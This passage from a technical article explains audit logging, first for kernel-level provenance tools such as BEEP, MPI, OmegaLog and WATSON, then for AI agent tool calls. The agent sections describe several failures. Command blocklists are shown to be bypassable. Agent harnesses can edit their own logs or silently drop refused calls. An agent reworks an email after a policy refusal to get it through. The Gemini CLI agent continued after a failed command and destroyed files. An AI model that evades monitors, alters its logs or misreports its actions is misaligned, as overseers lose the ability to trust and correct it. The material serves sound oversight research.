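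Kuperman and Spafford tested their audit library on Red Hat Linux 5.1, mainly recording functions that often cause security problems. The extra data helped uncover two previously unreported race conditions in common programs. Still, a call to a function that copies text is hardly closer to "user saved notes.txt" than a write to a file descriptor is. A developer can also bypass the library, for example by building the functions it records into the program itself. They described the library as a source of audit data that offered no guarantee of security.

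### Provenance graphs and dependency explosion

A provenance graph makes Ana's save easier to follow because its arrows show which way the data moved. One arrow leads from the old notes.txt to the editor, and another from the editor to the temporary file that became the new notes.txt. An investigator can follow the arrows backward to find where a file's contents came from, or forward to find what those contents may have affected.

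This works well for programs that do one thing and exit. Long-running programs cause trouble because the graph has one node for the whole process. Suppose a browser reads 200 inputs and then writes 50 files. The graph needs only 250 arrows, but the records don't show which input the browser used for which file. Any of the 200 could have contributed to any of the 50:

200 × 50 = 10,000 possible links

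If each file actually had one source, 50 of those links are real and 9,950 are false. If the browser instead read and wrote at a steady pace, about half the links, roughly 5,000, remain, because a file can't depend on data that arrived after it was written.

This growth is called dependency explosion, and it spreads from one program to the next. If a mail program that has been running all day attaches one of the 50 files to a message, the message's possible sources include all 200 of the file's possible sources, along with everything the mail program had read by then.

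Lee and colleagues measured the problem in a realistic test. A user kept a browser and a mail program open for 29 minutes, visited 11 websites and viewed 14 emails, one of which led to a harmful download. The graph from the Linux audit log linked the browser to 225 connections, only one of which had supplied the file.

The connection closest in time went to Google, so choosing it would have given the wrong answer. Firefox had another thread write the file later, and 21 harmless connections were active in the meantime.

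### Dividing a process into units of work

Lee and colleagues based their tool, BEEP, on the observation that long-running programs mostly run a loop that waits for a request, message or keystroke, handles it, and waits again. They found such a loop in all 94 long-running Linux applications they checked, which ranged from web servers to text editors. BEEP treats each pass through the loop as a unit of work with its own inputs and outputs.

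Someone first runs the program on typical tasks under an analysis tool, which finds the main loops and the places in memory where one unit passes work to another. BEEP then modifies the program's machine code to make a special system call at each of these points. Linux's audit system records these calls along with the ordinary ones. During an investigation, BEEP searches backward through the log from a suspicious event and keeps only the units connected to it.

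The memory locations matter because a single task can involve several units. In the browser test, one unit received the page and another wrote the file. If BEEP had only split the process into units, it would have removed the true link along with the false ones.

In that test, BEEP reduced the graph from 354 arrows to 23 and traced the download to the right email. In another test, a user had three confidential files open in Vim and pasted text from one into a web page. BEEP identified the source file by linking the unit that copied the text to the unit that pasted it. For 100 files picked at random from a volunteer's day of computer use, BEEP reduced the average graph from 786 arrows to 67.

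BEEP slowed programs by less than 1.4% and enlarged the log by about 12% on average, though by 37% for Firefox. Its main drawback is that someone has to train it beforehand on every long-running application, and programs run 10 to 200 times slower during training. If nobody has trained BEEP on a program, it treats the whole process as one unit.

The training can also miss some program behavior. In *MPI* (2017), Ma, Zhai and colleagues trained BEEP on Firefox without using the "Go back" button, and the resulting graph broke off at a page where the user had pressed it. They also found BEEP's units too small. Five minutes of browsing in 11 tabs produced a graph with thousands of nodes, because every scroll or mouse movement could start a new unit.

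### Asking the developers what counts as a task

Ma and colleagues reasoned that a program already has a data structure for each kind of task it performs, such as a browser tab or an FTP session (a login to a file transfer server). In their system, MPI, a developer marks these structures in the source code. The compiler then finds where the program switches between tasks and adds code that records each switch.

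Firefox, with about 8 million lines of code, needed 36 annotations, which the compiler used to find 6,867 places to add recording code. Vim needed eight. A developer can set MPI to treat each file that Vim edits as a task, so the calls in Ana's save would belong to the same unit as Vim's other work on notes.txt.

A program's activity can be correctly divided in several ways. Firefox's, for example, can be divided by window, tab or website visited. In a test with an FTP server that had exposed confidential files, BEEP's graph had 962 nodes, one for each command or other object. Dividing the activity by connection reduced this to 224 nodes, and dividing it by user reduced it to 78. The division by user is best for deciding whom to question, but an investigator who wants to know which session leaked a file would need the division by connection. The developer has to anticipate which divisions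 an investigator will want.

MPI needs no training and produced about a quarter as many units as BEEP on average. It added 18% to the Linux audit log for Firefox, compared with BEEP's 42%. However, it requires the source code, recompiling the program, and someone who understands both the code and the program. A tool that suggests which structures to mark reduced the work to between minutes and hours per program. *autoMPI* (Alhanahnah, Ma and colleagues, 2022) later automated the annotation.

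### Using the logs that programs already write

Many server programs already record their work in their own logs. A web server lists the pages people request, and a database can list every query. *OmegaLog* (Hassan, Noureddine et al., 2020) gives the example of a break-in at an online shop. The database log contained the suspicious query but not the address it came from. The load balancer, a program that distributes incoming requests among the web servers, had logged the address but not the query. The kernel's records connected the programs but also connected the query to thousands of innocent requests.

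Their tool, OmegaLog, combines the three kinds of record:

1. Before the program runs, OmegaLog searches its machine code for the statements that write log messages, and works out the orders in which those messages can appear.
2. While the program runs, a kernel module checks each write call for log messages. It adds the process, thread and time to each message and puts a copy in the audit log.
3. During an investigation, OmegaLog uses the expected order of the messages to find where each request starts and ends. It divides the process there and attaches the messages to the graph.

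If a web server always logs "accepted connection" and later "closed connection", the system calls a thread makes between those two messages belong to one request.

The messages divide the process into units, as BEEP's special calls do, and also add facts the kernel never had. In a test where someone downloaded a sensitive file from an FTP server, the graph included the account name used to log in. BEEP could have separated that session from the others but could not have identified the account.

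Hassan and colleagues tested OmegaLog on 18 applications. It recovered at least 90% of the log statements in 14 of them, but only 64% in PostgreSQL and 31% in wget, mostly because these two programs look up translated versions of their messages while running. They report an average slowdown of 4%. Analyzing a program beforehand took from seconds to more than an hour.

OmegaLog needs at least one log message in a program's main loop. It also has difficulty with programs that start several requests at once and log each one only when it finishes, because the system calls of different requests get mixed together. If Ana's editor logged nothing when it saved, her save would remain a series of opens, writes and renames.

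BEEP, MPI and OmegaLog all rely on the program for information about units and tasks, and a program that an intruder controls can supply false information. This risk is the reason for auditing in the kernel. According to *SoK* (2023), a survey of auditing research by Inam, Chen and colleagues, researchers have shown that a compromised program can mislead investigators about where one unit ends and the next begins.

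An investigator can check some of these claims against the kernel's records. If an editor logs that it saved notes.txt, the records should contain a matching write or rename. But if the editor attributes a real save to the wrong document window, the kernel's records won't show the error.

### Recognizing activities from recurring patterns

*WATSON* (Zeng, Chua and colleagues, 2021) describes a tool of the same name that looks for recurring patterns in the kernel's records without changing the programs. Someone who has read enough audit logs would recognize Ana's rename as a save, and the tool is designed to learn this kind of recognition from examples.

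It first turns each event into three parts: the process that acted (h), the type of call (r) and the object of the call (t). A model assigns a list of 64 numbers, called a vector, to each part. It adjusts these during training until, for the events in the log,

h + r ≈ t

WATSON assigns similar vectors to objects that programs use in similar ways, even if their names have nothing in common. For example, a C compiler passes its output to the next program through a temporary file with a random name. The name is different each time, but WATSON assigns these files similar vectors because they are used in the same way. It could do the same for an editor's temporary files.

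The distance between h + r and t also measures how unusual an event is. In Zeng and colleagues' data, the distance was 0.42 when a command shell started Vim and 6.24 when Vim started a shell as part of an attack.

WATSON next follows the data from a starting file through the programs that handled it, and treats the connected events as one behavior. It combines the events' vectors, giving rare events more weight, and groups behaviors whose combined vectors are similar enough. An analyst examines one example from each group and labels it, for example, as "compile and upload a program". WATSON can then apply that label to the rest of the group.

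The evaluation covered 17 everyday activities and 8 simulated attacks in 5,280 login sessions. On average, WATSON found 94.2% of the sessions that contained a given behavior, and 92.8% of the sessions it selected did contain that behavior. It missed 4 of the 80 attack sessions and mistook 2 of the 5,200 ordinary sessions for attacks. In the attack sessions, it reduced the number of events analysts had to examine by a factor of 134.

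WATSON scored lowest on two tasks that differed only in whether the user edited a file with vim or vi before uploading it. It kept confusing the two, which counted as an error but would matter little to an investigator. A more serious limitation is that each volunteer performed each everyday task 150 times. Real work is less regular, so WATSON might do worse on a busy office computer.

### Where the research stands

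Inam and colleagues found the same trade-off throughout the research they surveyed. Kernel records cover the whole machine but contain little information about what applications were doing. Application records contain more, including details that only the application can record, such as which browser tab a download came from. But they often take a lot of work to set up and can't cover every security-relevant event.

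Limited storage makes the problem worse, because a single computer can produce gigabytes of audit records a day and some companies delete them within days. Researchers have therefore developed ways to remove records that seem unnecessary. Inam and colleagues tested eight of these methods. The most aggressive one shrank the logs by 87.3%, but methods that removed more tended to make unusual behavior harder to detect.

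One of the surveyed methods removes records of temporary files that no longer matter to the state of the system. This loses no information about what notes.txt now contains. But if an editor makes a backup and deletes it, as Vim 5.1 did, removing the backup's records also removes part of the pattern a reader would use to recognize a save.

More recent systems have tried to avoid changing the applications, for example by using the processor's trace of executed instructions. Others give a summary of the events to a large language model, which describes the activity in ordinary language and judges whether it looks like an attack. The model encodes broad knowledge of what programs are normally for, so it may well identify the way an unfamiliar editor saves files. But its description is still an inference from the same events, and fluent wording can make a guess look like a recorded fact.

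Assuming that the record is complete is also still optimistic. A pattern may be unrecognizable if the recorder loses as many events under load as the graph-building tools that Houssel and colleagues tested.

### The same records for a backup and a theft

Suppose all of this works and an investigator can correctly label an activity as "copied a directory to an external disk". Ana and Ben both administer a file server and have permission to read /srv/designs. On different evenings, each packs the directory into an archive on an external disk. Ana is making a backup, and Ben plans to give the designs to a competitor.

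In both cases, the log shows a program opening each file for reading, creating an archive and writing to it. The user IDs, process numbers and times differ, but these have nothing to do with the purpose. If Ana had been the thief and Ben had been making the backup, every field in both sets of records would have been the same.

This is more than a shortage of detail. The kernel fills in an audit record from the system call and from its own data, and neither includes the user's purpose. Two people who make the same calls under the same conditions therefore leave the same records, whatever they want. Any method that uses only the records must then give both cases the same answer. If R stands for the records and f for the method,

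if R(backup) = R(theft), then f(R(backup)) = f(R(theft))

The method f could be a search rule, a provenance graph, a trained model or an experienced investigator. Whether it outputs "backup" or "theft", it will be wrong about one of the two people. More detailed records would help only if they captured a difference in how the two people behaved.

Thieves often do behave differently, and this is the best argument for looking for intentions in audit logs. A thief may work at odd hours, copy files that have nothing to do with the job, or delete the evidence afterward. Such differences change the odds without settling the matter. Suppose there is one theft for every 1,000 backups, and copying at three in the morning is 20 times as common among thefts as among backups. The odds for a copy made at that hour are then

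(1 : 1,000) × 20 = 20 : 1,000

The probability is about 2%. That may justify a closer look, but about 98% of the people flagged this way would be innocent. If Ben also knows the backup schedule and keeps to it, the factor of 20 falls toward 1 and the time of the copy is no longer evidence.

Zeng and colleagues tested WATSON on a simulated employee who disguised the theft of a document as routine programming work. WATSON separated the theft from real programming because one step of the imitation failed, which changed how data flowed between the files. In another test, a user opened a harmful email attachment that didn't work as its sender had planned. WATSON grouped this with normal behavior because the records showed only someone downloading a file and running it. That description of the user's actions was accurate, but it left out the sender's intention.

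Zeng and colleagues define a behavior as an intended goal of the user, but WATSON compares flows of data. In ordinary work, similar data flows usually reflect similar goals, so the labels are useful. Someone who deliberately imitates another activity can produce similar data flows with a different goal, a problem that Zeng and colleagues leave open.

An investigator would normally look outside the log, for example for a maintenance schedule that lists Ana's backup or a request for it from her manager. This evidence can show that she had permission, which is often what an employer needs to know, although someone with permission can still have a second motive. Her purpose can also change after she makes the copy. If Ana made an honest backup in March and decided to sell it in June, no record from March could have shown a theft.

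### Evidence from the keyboard and mouse

Keyboard and mouse input shows what a person did more directly than system calls do. If the log showed that Ana pressed the save shortcut just before the editor's rename, an investigator could rule out an automatic save. Inam and colleagues describe a system that applies this idea to whole programs by linking system calls to the buttons, windows and other interface elements involved.

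BINDER, which Cui, Katz and Tan presented in 2005, used user input to detect malicious software on personal computers. It recorded keyboard and mouse events along with process activity and network connections. If a program made a connection soon after the user typed or clicked in it, BINDER treated the connection as caused by the user. It treated other connections as suspicious, except those from programs such as automatic updaters.

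BINDER relies mostly on timing. It can show that Ana was using her mail program shortly before it sent a message, but not that she asked it to send that message. A malicious program that waited for her to click before acting would therefore look less suspicious than one that acted while she was away from her computer.

Gyrus (2014), by Jang, Chung and colleagues, compared the content as well. The user worked in a virtual machine, a simulated computer controlled by software outside it. That software drew its own copy of the text over the application's text boxes, so it had the exact text the user saw. When the user pressed "send", Gyrus computed what the outgoing message should contain and blocked traffic that didn't match.

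This is much stronger evidence, because it ties a particular text to a particular action by the user. But it takes more preparation, since Gyrus has to be set up for how each application displays and sends its text, and it suits only activities where the user can see what will leave the computer. Ana can't check an archive of 10,000 design files the way she can check an email before sending it.

*User-Driven Access Control* (Roesner, Kohno and colleagues, 2012) applied the idea to permissions. An application that uses the camera includes a camera button, which the operating system draws and protects from the application. When the user clicks the button, the system gives the application access to the camera. A file chooser can work similarly, and an editor then receives only the file that Ana picks.

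This helps an auditor because the same action provides both the permission and the evidence. A log could record that Ana chose notes.txt in the system's own window and that the editor received access as a result. The kernel's usual record of an open shows only that Ana's account had permission to read the file, which would also be true if the editor had opened it without her knowledge.

Even when the system records a click correctly, the reader can draw the wrong conclusion about what Ana wanted. She may have clicked the wrong button by mistake, or a misleading message next to the button may have persuaded her to click it. She may have been following instructions from someone whose purpose she didn't know, or someone else may have been using her computer while she was away.

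Input records would also leave Ben's case unresolved. They could show that a person at the keyboard selected /srv/designs and started the copy, which would make it much less likely that malicious software was responsible, but Ana's records would show the same for her backup. A work order or a prompt to an AI agent can include a stated purpose, but Ben could write "weekly backup" whether or not that was his purpose.

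## What a tool gateway records about an AI agent

When Ana asks an AI agent to correct a date in notes.txt, her request passes through several programs before the file changes. Each can keep a log but has information about only part of the event.

### The path of a tool call

The agent might handle Ana's request as follows:

1. The harness, the software that runs the agent, sends the language model her request and a list of available tools, with the arguments each one accepts.
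2. The model outputs a tool call that names the tool read_file and gives the path notes.txt.
3. The harness turns this text into a structured message, compares it with its permission rules and may ask Ana to approve it.
4. The tool gateway identifies the agent, applies the organization's own rules, logs the call and forwards it.
5. The tool makes system calls to open and read the file, then returns the text.
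6. The gateway logs the response and passes it back. The harness gives it to the model, sometimes shortened, and the model outputs the next call, this time to change the date.

| Where | What a log there can contain | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Harness, before sending | The model's exact output, the conversation that led to it, and any approval | Whether the tool received the same call |
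| Gateway | The agent's identity, the message it forwarded, the decision and the response | What the tool did to produce that response |
| Tool | The file or record it reached, and any errors | Why the agent made the call |
| Harness, on return | The result as the model received it | Anything the tool left out of its response |

The first call might leave these two entries in the gateway's log, a constructed example:

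```
time=09:14:03.120 call=c-88 agent=ana-assistant user=ana
  tool=read_file args={"path":"notes.txt"} decision=allow
time=09:14:03.161 call=c-88 status=ok bytes=46
```

Tool calls and system calls are both requests for another program to act on the caller's behalf, but they differ in ways that matter to an auditor.

| | System call | Tool call |
|---|---|---|
| Form of the request | A number and register values, some of which are addresses | A message that contains the tool's name and all the arguments |
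| Available operations | A few hundred, with documented effects | Whatever the tools' developers provide |
| Who carries it out | The kernel that received it | A separate program, often on another machine |
| Time before it takes effect | Usually well under a millisecond | Milliseconds, or hours if a person has to approve it |

The gateway's log is more useful than the kernel's in one respect, because an entry for a tool called send_email already identifies the activity, which systems like BEEP had to work out from reads and writes. But unlike the kernel, the gateway records requests that another program will carry out, as a monitor in front of the kernel does. If a tool returned "ok", the gateway would log that result even if the tool had changed nothing.

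### One copy of the arguments

An argument race depends on the monitor and the kernel reading the same memory at different times. A tool call doesn't normally allow this, because the message contains the text itself rather than its memory address. Once the gateway has received the whole message, the agent can't change it. A gateway that logs that message and forwards the same bytes meets the single-copy condition.

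The same mismatch occurs, even in a single thread, when a component logs one version of a call and sends another. A harness might log the model's output with the path notes.txt, then add the agent's project directory to the path and send /work/reports/notes.txt. An investigator who assumed the agent was working in Ana's home directory would look at the wrong file. The harness can avoid this by logging the call after making its last change, or by logging both versions.

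Two programs can also interpret the same message differently. Most tool calls use JSON, a text format in which each value has a name. If a message contains the name "path" twice, some programs use the first value and others use the last. A gateway could then log one file while the tool opened another, even though nobody had changed the message. To prevent this, the gateway can reject messages that repeat a name, or it can interpret each message once and build both the log entry and the forwarded message from the result.

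Some differences are deliberate. A gateway may insert a password that should never appear in a log. It can log the final message with a marker in place of the password, so the reader knows what is missing.

In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) describe Aegis, a system that two of them helped to build. Aegis checks each tool call and allows it, blocks it or holds it for a person to review. For each call, it logs the tool's name, the full arguments, the output, the time and the decision. Across 1,000 calls, it added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds per call, which is negligible next to the 1 to 30 seconds a model typically takes to respond.

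Aegis extracts a tool call's arguments inside the agent's framework and sends them to a separate service, which decides whether to allow the call, much as Janus's kernel module consulted an ordinary process. Aegis's record is therefore accurate only if the framework runs the call with the arguments Aegis checked. If a call waits for a reviewer, the system state it depends on also has more time to change before the call runs.

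### References that change before the tool acts

Even if the log records the same arguments that the tool receives, an argument may refer to something that changes. Path names cause this problem in system calls, and tool calls add other kinds of reference.

Suppose Ana reviews the latest version of a program and asks the agent to deploy the branch "main". In Git, a common version control system, a branch is a name that points to its newest commit, or saved version of the project. The gateway logs the call at 10:00:00. Ben adds a change to the branch at 10:00:01, and the tool fetches the branch at 10:00:02. The log accurately records the argument the tool received, "main", but the tool deploys Ben's change, which Ana never reviewed.

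| Reference in the call | What can change | A more reliable identifier |
|---|---|---|
| A path name | The working directory, a link or the file | Inode and device numbers, with a hash of the contents |
| A web address | The page, or the address it redirects to | A hash of the page the tool received |
| A branch name | The commit it points to | The commit's hash |
| A record number | The record's contents, or the record itself if the database reuses the number | The record's permanent identifier and version |

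The tool should return the identifier of the object it used, so the gateway can log it with the response. The gateway shouldn't look up the identifier before forwarding the call, because the reference could change before the tool uses it.

The agent can also put the identifier in the call. If it asks the tool to deploy a particular commit, Ben's change doesn't affect what is deployed. For a record that may change, some services accept a condition, such as "update record 17 only if it is still version 5". The service then checks the version and updates the record in one operation, and the log shows which version the agent had read.

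*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives a constructed example in which an agent's log identifies an email attachment by its hash, and the mail gateway computes a hash of the file it delivers. If the two hashes match, both records refer to the same content, whatever the file was called.

### Changes between two tool calls

Agents often read something in one call and act on it in the next. An agent might find that a meeting room is free at 3 p.m. and then book it, but someone else could take the room between the two calls. Both log entries would be correct, but neither would show that the first result was out of date when the agent used it.

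Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, examined this problem with a set of 66 tasks called TOCTOU-Bench. They started with 97 tasks from AgentDojo, a test framework with simulated banking, messaging, travel and office accounts, and removed those that test resistance to malicious instructions or need only one tool call.

Lilienthal and Hong checked the correct sequence of calls for each remaining task by hand. They labelled 56 of the 66 tasks vulnerable because one call read something, such as a calendar, and a later call relied on its staying the same. A change between those two calls could affect the task, but the label doesn't mean that such a change is likely.

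They then tested three defenses with an agent based on GPT-4o.

| Defense | How it works | Result on its own |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt rewriting | Rewords the user's request to discourage plans that check first and act later | Vulnerable plans fell from 55 to 53 |
| State integrity monitoring | Stops the agent before it completes a pair of calls that GPT-4o has labelled as risky | Detected 25% of vulnerable sequences in the reference solutions, and 14% in the agent's own plans |
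| Tool fusing | Combines two tools into one, so the model doesn't have to respond between them | The average gap between the two calls fell from 1.70 to 0.07 seconds in the messaging tasks |

The automatic detection was barely better than chance, scoring 0.62 on the reference solutions and 0.57 on the agent's plans, on a standard measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. GPT-4o had labelled the pairs using only the tools' descriptions, whereas Lilienthal and Hong had also considered the user's request and the agent's plan. For example, the risk of reading a calendar and then sending an email depends on whether the email relies on the calendar.

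With all three defenses, the share of executed runs that contained a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%. Out of 66 tasks, that is about eight down to five, so the improvement is based on very few cases. These rates are also hard to reconcile with the hand count, which found 55 of 66 plans (83%) vulnerable. Lilienthal and Hong don't explain the difference.

GPT-4o dates from 2024, so the results for its plans and timing may not apply to current agents. The count of 56 vulnerable tasks depends less on the model because it comes from the reference solutions.

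Tool fusing has the clearest benefit, but it doesn't make the two steps a single operation unless the service prevents other changes during the remaining 0.07 seconds. Fusing also replaces two entries in the gateway's log with one, so the fused tool should return what it read in the first step. Otherwise, the auditor will lose the information the second step depended on.

### The same click on a changed page

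*The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) surveys 39 papers and groups TOCTOU-Bench with a later study of agents that use web browsers. Rashidi traces the problems in both studies to authorization that is "checked once and trusted forever".

The later study, *Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), concerns changes within a single step. A browser agent reads a page or a screenshot of it, takes several seconds to choose an action, and then clicks. Before the click, the page might load an advertisement on top of the link the agent chose.

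Jiang and colleagues define the problem precisely. Let s_c be the state of the page when the agent reads it, and s_u the state when the agent acts. Bind(a, s) is the element or value that action a refers to in state s. The agent is vulnerable when

s_c ≠ s_u and Bind(a, s_c) ≠ Bind(a, s_u)

An action's target can change while the action stays the same. If the log records only the action, such as a click at a certain point on the screen, the reader can't tell which target the click reached.

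Jiang and colleagues tested ten open-source agents on nine constructed pages and five real websites. The seven agents that clicked at screen coordinates failed in all 14 cases. The other three referred to elements in the page's code, such as a particular button. They avoided errors when the layout changed, because the click either reached the same button or did not go through. But they failed whenever a value on the page changed or a time limit expired.

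In one of these cases, the user asked the agent to buy a ticket if it cost $600 or less. The price was $500 when the agent read the page and $700 when it clicked. The entry "clicked Buy" would be correct at either price, however precisely it identified the button. To check whether the agent followed the instruction, an auditor would need both the price the agent read and the price on the order.

As a remedy, Jiang and colleagues had the browser monitor the page while the agent was choosing an action. If anything relevant changed, the software cancelled the action and alerted the user. They tested this on one agent, running each of the 14 cases ten times. Every case produced an error without the check, and adding a warning to the agent's instructions made no difference. No errors occurred with the check.

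The check shortened the vulnerable period from about 10 seconds to 0.13 seconds and added less than 0.05 seconds to each step. However, harmless changes, such as a page refreshing its advertisements, can also trigger it. The result doesn't show how well the agent could still do its work, because an agent that cancelled every action would also have made no errors on this test.

Jiang and colleagues suggest that browsers could close the remaining gap by accepting an action together with a condition and performing the action only if the condition still holds. The log could then include the condition as evidence of what the agent relied on.

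### One command with three effects

Many agents have a tool that runs shell commands, and a command's effect can depend on files that its text doesn't describe. Suppose the gateway logs this call:

```
tool=run_shell args={"command":"mv a b"}
```

If a is a file, the command can do three things, depending on what b was beforehand.

| What b was | Effect |
|---|---|
| Nothing had that name | The file a gets the name b |
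| A directory | The file a moves into the directory and becomes b/a |
| Another file | The file a replaces b, whose old contents may be lost |

In all three cases, mv normally prints nothing and reports success, so the response entry is the same too, even though only the third case can destroy data. The log also omits the working directory, so the reader doesn't know where a and b were.

The agent can make its request less ambiguous by adding a slash at the end, as in `mv a b/`, so that the command fails unless b is a directory. Listing the directory first would help less, because another program could create or delete b before mv ran. A dedicated tool for moving files would be better still. It could refuse to overwrite anything by default, and return the full path of the result and the inode number of any file it replaced.

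A similar ambiguity in the Windows move command reportedly caused a user to lose files in July 2025. WinBuzzer's *Google’s Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses “Catastrophic” Failure* (2025) summarizes an account by Anuraag Gupta, a product manager who was testing Google's command-line agent. Gupta asked it to move a directory's contents into a new subdirectory. The agent's command to create the subdirectory failed, but the agent continued as if it had worked. Because the destination didn't exist, each move gave a file the destination's name and overwrote the previous file, so only the last one survived.

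A list of those move commands would have looked like an orderly transfer into a folder. Gupta concluded that the agent should have checked that the directory existed after trying to create it. The log would then also have shown that the directory was missing.

### One entry for thousands of system calls

mv at least has a narrow range of effects. A shell or code-execution tool can run any program, and the gateway still logs a single call. If an agent runs `./archive.sh` and this script copies 2,000 files, each copy might take six system calls: two to open the files, one to read, one to write and two to close them.

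2,000 × 6 = 12,000 system calls

The gateway's entry contains the script's name and its printed output. It doesn't list the files or commands in the script, and someone may have edited the script since it ran. Recording a hash of the script would at least let an investigator confirm which version ran.

The text of a short command may also not show everything the command does. In `rm *.tmp`, the shell replaces the pattern with the names of all files that match when the command runs, so the same text could delete two files or two thousand. The script or command may also start another program that keeps running after the tool returns its result.

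Even software designed to interpret commands can't reliably determine their effects from the text. Rashidi describes a study of 1,709 lists of forbidden commands from GitHub, which found that between 69.0% and 98.6% of the lists could be bypassed, depending on the method.

An organization can get more detailed records by giving the agent narrower tools, such as one for copying files and another for editing them. Each entry then describes a single operation, but the agent loses much of the flexibility of a shell. Tracing system calls instead lets the agent keep the shell, but produces far more data.

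Another option is to track changes in the file system. Rashidi describes YoloFS, which holds an agent's changes in a temporary stage and keeps snapshots so that users can undo mistakes. Comparing snapshots from before and after `./archive.sh` would show every file the script added, changed or deleted. The comparison would omit files the script only read, changes it later reversed, and effects outside the file system, such as an email it sent.

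### Coverage and fidelity

A log with an entry for every tool call can seem complete even if the entries contain very little. Nian and colleagues therefore measure two properties separately:

- Action coverage is the share of relevant actions that appear in the record at all.
- Record fidelity is the average share of the necessary fields that the record contains for those actions. The necessary fields are the smallest set from which a reader could reconstruct the action's effect.

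Suppose an agent sends ten emails, and an auditor needs five fields for each: the tool, recipient, text, attachment and result.

| Log | Coverage | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| All ten emails, but only the tool's name | 10/10 = 100% | 1/5 = 20% |
| Six of the emails, with all five fields | 6/10 = 60% | 5/5 = 100% |

The first log shows how many emails the agent sent but not where they went, which adding fields would fix. The second log describes six emails in full but has no entries for the other four, so adding fields would not fix it.

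Both measures depend on what the auditor counts as an action. The gateway's log covers `./archive.sh` completely if the auditor counts it as one action, but covers almost none of the 2,000 file copies if each counts separately. Nian and colleagues include both tool calls and file operations among the actions that may matter, so an auditor has to decide which to count before comparing two logs.

Fidelity also weights every field equally, although a missing recipient may matter far more than a missing result. The necessary fields may also include information that was not in the call. For `mv a b`, they would include the working directory and what `b` was before the move, so even a log with the full command would score below 100%.

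Nian and colleagues also prove a simple proposition about rules that a program could check from the record, such as "the agent may send attachments only to addresses inside the firm". If such a rule requires a certain field, and that field is missing from the records of every step that could help decide whether the agent followed the rule, the answer is "undecidable", however many of these records there are. For example, records without recipients can't show whether the agent followed the rule about attachments.

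An email sent inside the firm and one sent outside it would leave the same record, much like Ana's backup and Ben's theft. But the kernel never had information about Ana's and Ben's purposes, whereas the tool call included the recipient and the log's designer chose not to keep it. The recipient may also survive in another record of the same email, such as the mail server's log.

### The minimum fields in a draft standard

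The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, is working on guidance for identifying AI agents and controlling their access. The guidance began as a draft by Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*. An IETF working group adopted that draft, then replaced it in September with a new one, *AI Identity Management System*.

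The last version of the original, dated July 2026 and headed *AI-Auth* (Kasselman, 2026), requires every audit event to contain at least seven items. A log with only these items might look like this constructed example, in which Ana's agent sends an email.

| Required item | Entry |
|---|---|
| The agent's authenticated identifier | ana-assistant |
| The user or system it acts for, if any | ana |
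| The resource or tool | send_email |
| The action requested and the authorization decision | send, allowed |
| The time and an identifier that links related events | 10:02:14, c-91 |
| Any risk assessment that influenced the decision | normal |
| Any withdrawal of access or other remedy, and its cause | none |

This entry would be the same whether the email went to Ana's manager or to a competitor. Zhao, who also worked on *Auditable Agents*, criticizes the new draft because its seven minimum fields still include the requested action but not the arguments that determine the action's effect, such as the recipient. Zhao notes that OWASP, an organization that publishes security guidance, asks for these arguments in its advice on agents.

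The draft's list is only a minimum, and an implementer could include the recipient under "action requested". The July version also requires enough monitoring to reconstruct an agent's behavior afterward, which would be impossible for email without the recipients. But a developer could easily treat the seven items as a checklist and log only the tool's name. The 1980s requirements for operating systems were stricter, at least for files, because an entry for opening or deleting a file had to include the file's name.

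The draft is unfinished, so the list may change. Zhao proposes adding the arguments to the list and binding each approval to the exact arguments it covers. Ana's approval of an email to her manager would then not count as approval of an email to anyone else. The original draft also doesn't define a signed record of the authorization decision. *WIMSE Authorization Evidence* (2026), a separate proposal, responds to that omission.

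Logging every argument in full can expose private messages, medical details or passwords. The July version recommends that services log identifiers or hashes of access tokens, which are digital credentials, rather than the complete tokens. Similarly, a gateway could log an email's recipient in full but only a hash of each attachment. An auditor who later obtained a suspicious file could compare its hash with those in the log to check whether the agent had sent it.

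## Calls missing from agent logs and the use of a second record

A tool gateway can log only the calls that the harness sends it, so it misses any call that the harness refuses or drops first. Linux's audit system has an advantage here because the kernel writes the entries about untrusted programs.

The harness has similar control over the language model, but an investigator may also need to check the harness. It decides which calls to carry out, shortens the results and reports the outcome to the user. When it also writes the log, this is like `cat` writing its own audit records. The agent may also be able to alter the log. Aider, a coding harness, keeps its chat history in the project directory, among the files the agent edits.

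In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched the source code of sixteen agent frameworks, including OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, and found no log that an outsider could check against something the harness had not written. Three frameworks kept a separate audit log that preserved old entries, but its reader still has to trust the harness. In fourteen of the sixteen, the harness kept no durable session record, or it rewrote or deleted the record in normal operation.

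Language models did this scoring and had to cite a file and line each time. Models from two companies agreed that no framework had an outside record. Human annotators checked a sample of the other scores, but not the score for outside records. The survey left out products without public source code, such as Claude Code.

### Refused calls that left no entry

SWE-agent is an open-source harness for programming tasks. Dai and colleagues ran the released version 28 times with GPT-5.5 and kept their own copy of everything the model sent. The model made 412 tool calls, and 37 of them (9%) were missing from SWE-agent's log. The missing calls came from 19 of the 28 runs.

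| Reason | Missing calls |
|---|---|
| The model sent several calls in one reply, which SWE-agent doesn't allow | 21 |
| The call had an argument that SWE-agent doesn't accept | 14 |
| Unexplained | 2 |

In the 35 explained cases, SWE-agent refused the call and sent the model an error message, but logged neither the call nor the refusal. This was probably not concealment, because the harness's original paper, *SWE-agent* (2024), describes the log as a history of the interactions between the agent and its environment, and a refused call never reaches the environment.

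The number of gaps also depends on the model. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, 13 of 28 logs lacked calls, mostly because the model sometimes sent two to seven calls at once. Switching models can therefore make a log less complete even if the harness stays the same.

An auditor may need to know about a refused call even though it had no effect. Nian and colleagues describe an agent that tries to send an email, fails a policy check, changes the text and gets a person's approval on the second attempt. If the log contains only the final email, the auditor can't tell whether this was an ordinary approval or a way around the policy. Linux would normally record a refused file read and mark it success=no.

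SWE-agent rejected the calls before they reached any tool, so a tool gateway would not have recorded them. Only a record made between the model and the harness would contain them.

### What readers notice in a log

Dai and colleagues also tested whether a careful reader could make up for the lack of an outside record. They ran five harnesses (aider, cline, mini-SWE-agent, opencode and SWE-agent) on fourteen programming tasks, twice each, with Claude Sonnet 5 as the agent. Eight tasks recreated faults from production systems, and six came from SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of programming problems.

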